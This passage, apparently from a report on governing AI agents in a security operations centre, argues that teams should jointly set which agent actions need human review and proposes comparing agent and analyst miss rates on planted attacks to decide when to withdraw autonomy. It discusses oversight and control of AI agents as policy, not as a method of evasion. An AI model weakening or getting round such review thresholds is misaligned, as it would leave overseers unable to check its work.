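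The team as a whole should decide which agent actions need human review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the amount of autonomy that developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from activity to activity, and it advises teams not to leave permissions to individual habit. In a SOC, whether a human checks a given alert could otherwise depend on who is on shift.

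The company also has to decide in advance when to take away the agent's autonomy. REFINE's rule that a single missed threat triggers a revision is reasonable for rewriting instructions. It would be too strict for returning all the work to people, since the control group in the phishing trial missed about a fifth of malicious emails without any agent. A fairer test is whether the agent misses more than analysts do on the same cases. This means the company has to test its analysts too, by giving them planted attacks and counting how many they miss.
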